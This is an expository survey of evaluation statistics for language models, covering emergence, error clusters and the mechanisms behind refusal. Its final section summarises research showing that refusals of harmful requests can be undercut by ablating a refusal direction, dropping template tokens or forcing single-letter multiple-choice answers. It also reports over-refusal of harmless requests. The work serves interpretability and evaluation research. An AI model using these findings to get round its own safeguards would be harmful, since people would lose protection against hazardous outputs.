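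Other proposals derive the distribution from further statistical assumptions. *DecompRL* (2026) shows that the power law corresponds to an extreme-value distribution, which describes the largest of many random quantities. One can picture a problem as hard in several respects, with the hardest determining its overall difficulty. *EdgeBench* considers the possibility that difficulty is the product of many independent factors. For example, if a solution requires twenty steps, the probability of completing it is the product of twenty probabilities, and such products tend towards a log-normal distribution. But the log-normal density falls faster than any power of p near zero, so by the converse theorem it can approximate a power law only over a limited range.

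Training also affects the exponent. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, analyses a simplified model in which a linear predictor learns from noisy targets, and some inputs are much noisier than others. The exponent is the smaller of two numbers, one that increases as training data reduces the predictor's error and one that depends only on how many very noisy inputs there are. More training data therefore makes the curve steeper until the exponent reaches a limit set by the inputs. Levi found similar behaviour in two tests with real data, one on images that people label inconsistently and one on school mathematics. In the model, the targets are random rather than the predictor's answers, but Levi argues that this changes the constants and not the exponent.

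The Pythia models all attempted the same 128 problems, yet the exponent for the largest was nearly twice that for the smallest. The choice of problems can't explain this difference, so part of the explanation must lie in the networks. But the power law need not come from a single mechanism. A model may fail at one problem because it makes arithmetic errors and at another because it lacks a theorem, and the curve depends only on how many such problems there are. Researchers are more likely to find a mechanism if they ask why one model solves a particular problem a thousand times as often as another model does. They could then change a component and see whether p changes.

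### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

Repeated sampling counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, while exact-match scoring counts an answer as correct only if every token is correct. In 2022, Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent" for abilities that appeared abruptly in larger models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo responded in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule.

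If a model gets each token right independently with probability q, it gets a ten-token answer entirely right with probability q¹⁰. The table shows how the exact-match score changes as q improves steadily.

| Accuracy per token | Exact match, 10 tokens | Exact match, 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.01% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1.5% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 67% |

With forty tokens, a developer would see almost no ability at a per-token accuracy of 0.90 and a good deal of it at 0.99. She might look for a new circuit in the larger model, although the only change was a gradual improvement on every token.

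The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they may well cluster. If a model gets 90% of its answers entirely right and the rest entirely wrong, its accuracy per token is still 0.90, but its exact-match score is 90% rather than the calculated 35%. The developer therefore can't calculate one score from the other. She has to rescore the saved outputs, which requires no new training.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2023 paper as finding that 8% of the datasets with strong breakthroughs in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, remained emergent when the scoring rule changed.

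### Training runs that fall into two groups

Zhao and colleagues propose that many jumps in score with increasing model size reflect differences between training runs. Most studies train only one model at each size, but Zhao and colleagues trained small models on addition with 200 seeds at each size. The training examples had up to 35 digits and the test examples had 40. At many sizes the scores formed two groups, one from models that had learned to handle longer numbers and the other from models that had largely failed. As size increased, the most common score jumped sharply, while the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

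This can produce an apparent breakthrough. Suppose every run scores either 0% or 90%, and the probability of a successful run at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises evenly from 9% to 81%, but a developer who trains one model per size will not see this steady rise. She has about a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 0% to 90%, at any size from the second to the fifth. Two developers could easily disagree about how large a model must be to have the ability, even if both measured correctly.

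The same grouping appeared in a larger model. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion parameters, replaced some of its top components with random values, and continued training it in 80 separate runs on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near 0% because they could not produce an answer in the required format. At 10% MMLU, some runs stayed near zero and others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20% MMLU, all 80 runs scored around or above that level. A version with 1.5 billion parameters did so consistently at 10% MMLU.

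They also checked whether exact-match scoring had created the groups. For addition, they replaced accuracy with the largest loss on any token in the answer, where loss is the negative log of the probability the model gave the correct token. The two groups remained, as they did for MMLU, where a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). The distribution of the same models' ordinary training loss had only one peak. This is good evidence that the groups are not merely an artefact of scoring, although the MMLU runs shared most of their starting weights and so may vary less than fully independent runs.

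The average was particularly misleading in an experiment on English grammar. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70% on sentences that distinguished the rules. With six layers, most models scored 100% and some scored 0%. An average of, say, 85% for the six-layer models would wrongly suggest that each one applies the correct rule most of the time.

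These results support parts of both sides of the dispute. Individual models do differ in whether they have learned something, but the size at which a single series of models shows a jump need not be a threshold. Zhao and colleagues did find thresholds of another kind. In the addition task, no one-layer model generalised to longer numbers, and a group of successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers. Successful runs became the majority only at larger sizes.

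### Whether real transitions remain

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ten training runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model saw a sequence of digits, then the beginning of the same sequence, which it had to continue. The probability the model gave the correct token stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply between two saved checkpoints. The timing varied with the seed. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and some runs of the smaller models never learned it.

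A sharp rise in probability is not conclusive evidence of a sudden change in the network, even though probability is a continuous measure. Suppose the network's raw score for the correct token, relative to the alternatives, rises steadily from −4 to 4. The token's probability rises from 2% to 98%, but 76 percentage points of that rise occur while the score moves from −2 to 2. Loss is a better measure of the early stages, because it falls by the same amount when the probability rises from 0.01% to 0.1% as when it rises from 1% to 10%.

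Baherwani and colleagues found stronger evidence by intervening on the model. Transformers, the usual design for language models, have components called attention heads, which determine how much each position in the text draws on earlier positions. The researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it, which recovered most of the improvement. For the repeated sequence, some heads had learned to attend to the previous token and others to copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and the model needed both. This explanation of the jump is mechanistic because changing the proposed parts changes the behaviour.

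The researchers selected the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt used to measure the recovery, so the effect may be smaller on new prompts. The models also have fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks are elementary. However, in artificial tasks where the researchers knew the correct attention pattern, supplying it during training almost eliminated the long delay before learning. This makes it more plausible that the delay comes from having to find the pattern, at least for skills of this kind.

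The intervention shows what a particular run acquired at its jump, but not why one seed reached its jump earlier than another. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that larger models succeed more often because they have more heads, and so more chances to find the right pattern. This explanation is partly statistical and resembles repeated sampling. If each head independently had a 5% chance of finding the pattern, 8 heads would succeed 34% of the time and 32 heads 81% of the time. Real heads train together, so these figures are only an illustration.

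Sudden learning is also compatible with the smooth fall in overall training loss as models grow. Baherwani and colleagues attribute to Michaud and colleagues the hypothesis that a language model learns many separate skills, each abruptly but at different times, so the total loss looks smooth. The smooth curve would then be another average that resembles none of the individual curves it combines. Baherwani and colleagues regard their results as support for this hypothesis, but they examined only a handful of simple tasks in language models, which provide limited evidence about the overall loss.

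## Error clusters: chance, shared features and shared causes

An overall error rate is also an average, so the error rates on individual topics can differ widely from it. Suppose the developer gives a model 100 questions on each of 1,000 topics, and the model gets 5% of all the questions wrong but 12% of those on tenancy law. The tenancy law questions form a slice, a subset of test cases that share some property. A slice with a higher error rate than the overall rate is an error cluster.

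The model may be no worse at tenancy law than at anything else, in which case the 12 errors are due to chance. Alternatively, tenancy questions may be harder for the model, so that the topic predicts errors on new questions. The errors may even share a cause inside the network, such as a component that confuses landlords with tenants. New tenancy questions can distinguish chance from real difficulty, but they can't show a shared cause, because a topic may be hard for many unrelated reasons. Showing a shared cause requires changing the proposed cause and seeing whether the errors go away.

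### Clusters that appear by chance

If the model has a 5% chance of getting each question wrong, independently of the others, it will make five errors per topic on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2. The chance of 12 or more errors in a given topic is 0.43%. A count that high in tenancy law would be good evidence of a weakness if the developer had chosen that topic in advance. But she has 1,000 topics, so she should expect about four to show 12 or more errors even if the model is equally good at all of them. The chance of at least one such topic is about 99%.

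The simplest remedy for this problem of multiple comparisons is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the risk of any false alarm below 5% across 1,000 topics, the developer has to test each topic at 0.005%. The probability that a topic has 15 or more errors by chance is 0.014%, and the probability of 16 or more is 0.004%, so she should flag a topic only if it has at least 16 errors.

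A threshold this strict also misses real weaknesses. Suppose 20 of the topics have a true error rate of 15%, and the other 980 have a rate of 5%. The table shows how many topics from each group she should expect to flag.

| Errors needed to flag a topic | Ordinary topics flagged, of 980 | Difficult topics flagged, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 17 |
| 13 | 1.4 | 15 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 9 |

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged topics to a chosen level q. For each of L topics, the developer computes a p-value, the chance of at least as many errors as observed if the topic is ordinary. She ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most qr/L, and flags the first r topics. With q at 10%, the threshold in the example would typically be 13 errors. Chance alone would produce about 1.5 such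 topics in 1,000, less than a tenth of the 16 or so that she flags.

Both methods require counting every comparison. Fifteen yes/no properties, used singly or in combinations of two or three, define 4,090 slices. A developer who looks through all of them and tests only the worst has still made 4,090 comparisons.

If she can't count the comparisons, she can search for clusters in one set of questions and test the few she finds on a held-out set. A topic that had 12 errors by luck should have about five in a hundred new questions, because of regression to the mean, while a difficult topic should have about 15. If she tests only the 21 topics with 12 or more errors and applies the Bonferroni correction to those alone, a topic needs only 13 errors on the new questions to pass, and about 13 of the 20 difficult topics will pass both stages.

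However, if she had fixed the 1,000 topics in advance, pooling both sets would have worked better. With 200 questions per topic, a single Bonferroni test requires 25 errors and finds about 17 of the 20. Held-out data is most useful when a person or a program defines the slices after seeing the errors.

In an audit of Claude Haiku 4.5, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026, *Measurement Under Selection*) tested 34 properties of questions about long documents. In the data used for the search, questions dense in names and similar phrases had an error rate 36 percentage points lower than the rest (p = 0.008). Correcting for the 34 candidates raised the p-value to 0.28, and the difference shrank to 5 points on held-out questions.

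They also measured false alarms by shuffling the errors so no real pattern remained. In the 41-property version of the audit, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flagged at least one property in 4.6% of shuffles, and a held-out check reduced this to 1.4%. Their own screening method, which compares the real properties with shuffled copies, did worse, at 23% before the held-out check and 8.5% after.

Finding no clusters in a small test is weak evidence that there are none. When Repantis and colleagues planted one real pattern in simulated audits of 115 to 160 questions, their method confirmed a 15-point difference in error rate less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be at least 36 points before the method confirmed it in about 80% of simulations.

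### How programs find slices

If the data has labelled attributes, a program can search combinations of them for clusters of errors. Slice Finder, described in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), did this with either a decision tree or a systematic search through possible combinations. It controlled false discoveries with alpha-investing, a method for tests that arrive one after another.

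Photographs and free text often have no such labels. Many later programs therefore convert each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar cases close together. They group similar cases that the model tends to get wrong, rank the groups by error rate, and leave a person or another model to name them. *Domino* (2022) uses embeddings that put images and text in the same space, so it can also generate a text description of each group.

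More recent methods rely more on language models. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to describe the ability that each test question requires. It embeds these descriptions, repeatedly divides them into smaller clusters, and has the language model summarise each cluster, which produces a tree of abilities from broad to narrow. It then looks for branches where the tested model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. On a mathematics test, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

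Zeng and colleagues do not correct these tests for multiple comparisons, but they check the results on separate questions, where accuracy on the weak branches was also generally below the threshold. They also used the branches to generate training data aimed at a model's weaknesses in mathematics, and this data improved its accuracy 2.5 times as much as data aimed at mathematical ability in general. A developer can therefore benefit from a slice without knowing why the model is weak there.

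### Whether the slices are real

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people draw correct conclusions from discovered slices. The researchers showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs in which an image model had often failed to detect an object. Some groups came from Domino, some from a program called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. For each group, the students described the kind of photograph they thought the model did badly on, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers then gathered up to 40 photographs that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points lower than on that type of object in general.

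The researchers found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. Of the descriptions checked, 73% of Domino's were correct, compared with 49% of PlaneSpot's and 35% of those for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Some of the individual verdicts must be wrong, because an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of 7 to 12 points when measured on 15 to 40 photographs. The three methods ranked in the same order at the other thresholds they tried.

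Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a discovered slice were no more likely to be correct, with 60% correct compared with 61% of all the descriptions from the two programs. The students also disagreed about what the photographs in a slice had in common. For only a quarter of the slices did all three students who saw the slice give equivalent descriptions.

Johnson and colleagues suspect that the programs select the failures within a group and leave out the successes. Suppose a model misses the broccoli in 20 of 100 pizza photographs, and misses it just as often in other photographs. A slice containing only those 20 photographs would have an obvious theme and an error rate of 100%, but pizza would have nothing to do with the errors. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) makes the same point and presents a tool designed to find every case that fits a description, including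 those the model got right.

In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022), Plumb, Johnson and colleagues train models on artificial images so that each model has known weaknesses, then see which programs find them. This way, they don't have to guess which slices are real.

Some methods sort errors by what went wrong rather than by topic. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify the first major mistake in each of about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models, and to group the mistakes into 17 categories. Sorting by mistake can correct a misleading topic label. On three benchmarks whose difficulty is meant to come from reasoning, about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning. These included miscalculations and incomplete answers.

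To check the categories, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues asked a second language model to choose between the category assigned to an error and another picked at random. It chose the assigned one 92% of the time. This is a fairly easy test, since guessing would score 50% and a random category is often plainly wrong. The method also examines only failures, so it can't show that a model is weak at a particular skill. Calculation errors may be common because many questions require calculation. To find out, the developer would need to know how often the model calculates correctly.

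*ProbeLLM* (2026), an automated search for failures, reports that models with higher error rates had more failure clusters (a correlation of 0.864), and treats this as a sign that their failures are more varied. But clustering algorithms often find more clusters when given more cases. Clustering the same number of failures from each model would make the comparison fairer.

A better check is whether the error rate rises with the strength of the supposed property. *GH-ESD* (2025) keeps a proposed slice only if cases that fit its description more closely are more likely to be errors. For instance, if glare makes a model miss pedestrians, more glare should generally make it miss more of them.

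### Output probability as a predictor of errors

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found a graded property of this kind without searching through slices. Because language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of Internet text, the researchers predicted that a model would be more accurate when the correct answer was a probable piece of text, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant.

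One such task is decoding rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. The rule is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a high-probability sentence and 13% when it was a low-probability sequence of words. When it reversed the order of a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for high-probability answers and 53% for low-probability ones.

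The high-probability sentences came from a news site. The researchers made less probable ones by replacing some words with less expected words of the same length, and improbable ones by shuffling the result. All three kinds therefore matched in length, and someone who simply followed the rule would find them equally easy.

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output). The first term measures how well the output accounts for the input, and the second is how probable the output is as text. Only one decoded message fits a given cipher text, so the second term would make no difference if the network estimated the first perfectly. Its estimate is imperfect, so other messages remain possible and the second term affects the output.

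Suppose that, by a network's estimate, the correct message fits the cipher text 20 times as well as a near miss does. If the near miss is five times as probable in ordinary text as the correct message, the odds still favour the correct message by four to one. If the near miss is 100 times as probable, the odds favour the near miss by five to one, and the network gets the answer wrong. In one published example, GPT-4 decoded the invented name "Annathon" as "Annabeth".

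This explanation is statistical because the argument would apply to any imperfect predictor trained on the same text. It does not refer to any part of the network, and McCoy and colleagues do not claim that the network calculates the two terms separately. They place their analysis at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns the problem a system solves rather than how it solves it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) also uses the study to illustrate that level.

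The evidence is stronger than for most discovered slices. The researchers predicted the direction of the effect before measuring it, so they did not have to pick it out from thousands of candidates. They also varied the sentences while keeping the task the same. But the explanation doesn't predict that GPT-4 would score 13% on the improbable messages rather than 40%, or which of them it would get wrong.

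Training for reasoning weakened the effect but did not remove it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable.

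Token counts differed between common and rare tasks even when accuracy was almost the same. GPT-4 and the other earlier models were much better at forming acronyms from the first letters of words, a common task, than from the second letters, a rare one. o1-preview scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one, but it used far more tokens on the rare one. McCoy and colleagues suggest that probability could influence either how the model generates its reasoning or how it chooses between lines of reasoning. They could not tell which from outside the model, especially as OpenAI did not show users the reasoning.

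The GPT-4 and o1-preview scores are now mainly of historical interest. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test, a simple deterministic task like those above. Across six models, accuracy was 80.3% without reasoning and 99.3% with a high reasoning setting. Two Claude models answered all 500 questions correctly in both conditions, so they have no error cluster to explain on this test. Error clusters are therefore specific to a model and its settings, even when their explanation is general.

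### What would show a shared cause

Repantis and colleagues also built a set of 160 questions whose difficulty they controlled. Each question asked for a renewal code from a document full of tables. Some questions needed one lookup, from project to code, and others needed three, from project to vendor to subsidiary to code. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 65% of the three-lookup questions wrong, compared with 7.5% of the one-lookup questions. In several of the errors, it returned an intermediate result, such as the vendor, instead of the code.

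Chance does not plausibly explain a difference this large, and the researchers deliberately varied the length of the chain. The wrong answers suggest that the model stops before the end of the chain, but it could also return the vendor because it misread the next table or lost track of the question. Repantis and colleagues say that the answer does not reveal the model's internal reasoning.

*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) distinguishes observed errors, the categories that researchers sort them into, and the underlying ways of failing, which nobody can measure directly. Errors in the same category may have different causes, and one cause may produce errors in several categories.

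The cause may also lie outside the network, where inspecting the model would not reveal it. Zeng and colleagues applied their method to Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models in a category about ethical and sensitive communication. The category contained many toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused.

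When several models make the same errors, the cause may be the questions or similar training data. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models often agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more. A mechanism inside each network could still be involved, but these results suggest looking first for an attractive wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

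A developer who can train the same model several times has another way to look for a shared cause before she examines the network's internals. Suppose a cluster contains 20 questions, and the model answers each one wrongly in half of the training runs. If the errors have separate causes, the number of wrong answers per run should have a standard deviation of about 2.2, so most runs will produce between 6 and 14 wrong answers. If a single cause produces all the errors, each run should produce either 20 wrong answers or none, and the standard deviation will be 10. Some runs may be worse in general, which would also increase the standard deviation, so she should compare the cluster with 20 equally hard questions from elsewhere.

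A successful repair does not by itself establish what caused the errors. *EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents propose an explanation for a group of errors and specify how to test it before running the test. The system then tries out repairs and checks the best one on new cases. For a small model that was bad at sorting words, the tests supported an explanation based on repetition, and a prompt telling the model to copy the words exactly raised its accuracy from 12.0% to 25.6%. For another model, on questions about sounds, the tests supported none of the proposed explanations, but a procedure that made the model verify its answer before committing to it still raised accuracy from 43.0% to 60.2%. Liu and colleagues report this as a repair without a confirmed mechanism.

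Even the supported explanations need some caution. The agents in these experiments tested their explanations on the same cases that had suggested them, because the held-out groups would have been too small. They tested only the repairs on new cases. In both examples, the repairs changed the prompt or procedure and not the inside of the network, so they can show that such a change helps, but not which part of the network caused the errors.

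To test for a shared internal cause, the developer could use half of the cluster's errors to look for a component whose activations differ between right and wrong answers. She would then replace those activations with ones from correctly answered questions, much as Baherwani and colleagues moved attention patterns between checkpoints, and see how this affects the other half of the errors. She needs the second half because a network may have thousands of components, and the one that best separates right from wrong answers in the first half will do so partly by luck. She should also check that the same search doesn't work equally well on a network with random weights.

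If the errors share this cause, the same replacement should correct most of the held-out errors without changing answers that were already right. Moving activations the other way, from wrong answers to right ones, should produce the same kind of mistake. The developer also has to try the first replacement on errors outside the cluster. If it corrects 30 of 50 held-out errors in the cluster and 5 of 50 elsewhere, she has good evidence that the cause is mainly specific to the cluster. If it corrects 30 of 50 in both groups, the component matters for the model's errors in general, and she still doesn't know why they are more common in this slice.

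## Refusal rates: what an internal direction explains and what it leaves out

Researchers looking for the cause of refusals have intervened on activations and found directions in activation space that change how often a model refuses. A refusal rate can also change a lot while the model stays the same, so such a direction can help explain a change in the rate only if the network's behaviour changed.

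### Changes in the mix of requests

Suppose the developer now measures the refusal rate over all user requests. The model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. If 10% of requests are harmful, the overall rate is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 2%, or 10.8%. If the harmful share doubles to 20%, the rate rises to 19.6%, even though the model responds to each request as it did before.

In general, the overall rate is R = Σwᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ is the share of requests in category i and rᵢ is the refusal rate in that category. The change in R between two periods splits exactly into two sums:

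ΔR = Σr̄ᵢΔwᵢ + Σw̄ᵢΔrᵢ,

where a bar marks the average of the two periods. The sum with Δwᵢ is the effect of the mix, and the sum with Δrᵢ is the effect of behaviour within the categories. In the example no rᵢ changed, so the mix accounts for the whole rise of 8.8 points.

The two effects can also occur together. Suppose the harmful share doubles just as the developer releases an update, and the new version refuses 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. The overall rate rises from 10.8% to 19.8%, with the mix contributing 9.1 points and behaviour −0.1. The behaviour term is close to zero even though the model improved on both kinds of request, because the extra refusals of harmful requests (0.75 points) and the avoided refusals of harmless ones (0.85 points) nearly cancel. Detecting the improvement therefore requires looking at each category separately.

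The result also depends on how she draws the categories. Suppose 5% of the harmless requests contain violent words, and the model refuses 21% of those and 1% of the rest, which gives the 2% average. If the share with violent words rises to 10%, the average rises to 3%. With only two categories, she would mistake this for a change in the model's behaviour. She can avoid the problem by running one fixed set of requests through both versions of the model.

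### What counts as a refusal

The measured rate also depends on how the developer detects refusals. Many studies search the responses for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with WildGuard, a trained classifier, on responses to the 450 prompts of XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them. Three people also labelled the responses, and all three agreed on 401 of them. WildGuard gave the same label as the three people on 96.3% of those responses, and phrase matching did so on 90.0%.

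The people disagreed about the remaining 11%, many of which were neither clear refusals nor clear answers. One prompt, for example, was about where to take a friend for dinner. The model responded with a question about what kind of food the friend liked, and WildGuard labelled this a refusal. An update that made a model respond with questions more often could therefore raise its measured refusal rate.

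Classifier errors matter most when refusals are rare. If a model refuses 2% of harmless requests, and a classifier catches every refusal but also mislabels 4% of the answers as refusals, the measured rate will be 5.9%. About two-thirds of the recorded refusals would be false alarms, which no refusal mechanism inside the model could explain.

The format of the input can have a larger effect. A chat model receives each request inside a template, with marker tokens before and after it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, left out the tokens after the request. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 96% to 59% for Llama 3 8B, from 98% to 81% for Qwen2 7B, and from 100% to 85% for Llama 2 7B.

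Refusal rates also depend on the form of the answer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama 3.1 8B refused about 10% of the questions when they were open-ended. When they were multiple-choice and the model had to reply with a single letter, it almost never refused, even on questions it usually refused in open-ended form.

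The instruction to give only a letter had more effect than the list of options. For questions that Llama usually refused, Epifantsev and colleagues measured the probability that the response would begin with "I", as nearly all of its refusals did. The probability was about 50% with the options but no such instruction, and about 5% with the instruction.

### From one refusal direction to several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues subtracted a network's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. The result is a direction in the network's activation space. In each of 13 open chat models, they found one such direction that controlled refusal. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. One model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could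 be dangerous. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals of 100 harmful requests.

They chose each direction from many candidates by its effect on one set of prompts and tested it on another, so the selection does not explain the result. By the interventionist test, the direction is a cause of refusal. It is less clear what the direction represents, because the harmful and harmless requests differed both in content and in whether the model refused them.

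Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by including harmful requests that the models answered and harmless ones that they refused. At the last token of the request, activations grouped mainly by harmfulness, so those for refused harmless requests resembled those for other harmless requests. At the last token of the template, activations grouped mainly by refusal, and those for refused harmless requests resembled those for refused harmful ones.

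An intervention supported the distinction. After each harmless request, the researchers asked the models whether it could cause harm, and the models normally answered no. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to yes, while adding the refusal direction tended to leave it at no. A model may therefore refuse to explain how to kill the lights in a room even though its activations represent the request as harmless. The grouping describes averages, however, so the network may still represent some over-refused requests as harmful.

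Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the idea that a single direction controls refusal. They searched for cones in which every direction controls it. A cone is the set of directions formed by adding positive amounts of a few basic ones. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, so many different directions can pass the same causal test. This is an example of a wider problem, that the same evidence can fit more than one explanation. According to a review of this work in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, researchers also have to account for non-linear effects before treating two directions as separate mechanisms.

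### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. Joad and colleagues collected 11 kinds of request from four test sets. Six concerned safety or policy, including hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. Four others treated the model as a person, required an ability it lacked, left out necessary information, or had no determinate answer. The last, from XSTest, concerned over-refusal. For each kind, they computed a direction in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, again by comparing averages with those for harmless requests.

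They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma, the similarity between directions for different kinds of request was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to 0. Directions estimated for the same kind of request from different samples of prompts generally had a similarity of at least 0.95, so sampling error does not explain the differences between kinds.

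The similarities are less informative about what the directions have in common, because ten of the 11 used the same pool of harmless requests. If the average activations for two kinds of refused request and for the harmless requests are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two directions from the harmless average to the refused averages then meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.5. A value near 0.5 could therefore arise even if the two kinds of refusal had nothing in common.

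Interventions provide better evidence. Joad and colleagues added each direction to the models' activations on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the model had originally refused half of each. At high strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. They conclude that the directions act as a single control over how often the model refuses. The other two models behaved similarly, except that the direction from incomplete requests barely changed Qwen's refusal rates.

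But when a model refuses almost everything, the directions' effects can't differ much. With a direction added at moderate strength, Gemma refused 91% to 99% of the harmful prompts but 38% to 82% of the harmless ones, depending on the direction. Directions from safety-related requests generally made it refuse more harmless prompts. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the near-identical results hold only at high strength.

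At the weakest strength, Gemma refused 20% to 29% of the harmless prompts, well below the original 50%, even though the intervention was meant to push it towards refusal. One possible reason is regression to the mean, since the researchers had deliberately included many harmless prompts that the model had refused before. A new run without any intervention would give a better baseline than the 50%, which was fixed by how the prompts were selected.

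Removing directions revealed larger differences. When Joad and colleagues removed a direction derived from safety refusals, refusals of most safety-related requests fell close to zero, but the models still refused many of the four kinds of request unrelated to safety. The paper gives the remaining rate as roughly 30% to 50%, although individual values range from 11% to 49%. Only Gemma's rates, 34% to 45%, can be compared with a known starting rate, which was 100% because the requests were ones it had refused. The safety direction evidently contributes to these refusals but does not fully account for them.

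Removing any one of the 11 directions reversed at most about 14% of Gemma's refusals, even though adding any one of them could make it refuse nearly everything. A direction can therefore be enough to produce a behaviour without being what normally produces it.

Different directions also produced different kinds of refusal. When the researchers added the direction from requests that treated the model as a person, all of Gemma's refusals cited its nature or limited abilities. With the direction from crime-related requests, 88% of them cited safety or ethics. The contrast was weaker in the other two models.

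To check whether the directions reflected only the topics of the prompts, the researchers rewrote safety-related prompts to invite a refusal about ability while keeping the topic. With the direction computed from the rewritten prompts, 26 of 50 refusals cited ability, up from 6 without it. Five other rewritings changed the number by between −3 and +7, which chance could explain.

Joad and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to examine what the directions share. For each kind of request, they listed the 1,000 of 16,384 features that best distinguished refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. At each of three layers in Gemma, between 878 and 893 features appeared in all 11 lists. Other features appeared in only a few lists and seemed to concern particular topics or styles of refusal.

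The overlap is hard to interpret without a baseline. If fewer than 1,000 features distinguished the prompts, tied features would fill the remaining places, possibly the same ones in every list. Repeating the analysis with shuffled labels would show how much overlap the method produces anyway. The intervention is more convincing because adding the ten best features for each kind raised refusals, while adding random features had a much weaker and less consistent effect.

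Joad and colleagues also computed a direction for over-refusal, from harmless prompts the model answered to harmless prompts it refused, and found that its cosine similarity with the usual refusal direction was only about 0.10. This is surprising if over-refusals occur because some harmless requests produce the same internal signal as harmful ones. It also seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that refused harmless requests resemble refused harmful ones at the end of the template. The two studies used different models and measures, and differences in topic could also have lowered the similarity. A developer therefore can't assume that a direction found with harmful prompts explains her model's over-refusals.

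### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of refusal more closely in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote each request in four versions. One asked about something fictional or unknowable, another asked about something real but sensitive, and each of these two had a near-identical control that the model could answer. For example, all four might ask for a phone number, but for different targets.

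Each refused version had its own control, so the comparison avoids the problem of the shared harmless pool. Across six models, the knowledge and safety directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike, which is good evidence that they share a component.

Son and colleagues also report that each direction's projection onto the line midway between them has a length of 0.92 to 0.95. This length follows from the cosine between the two directions, so it is not separate evidence. Even directions at right angles would give 0.71.

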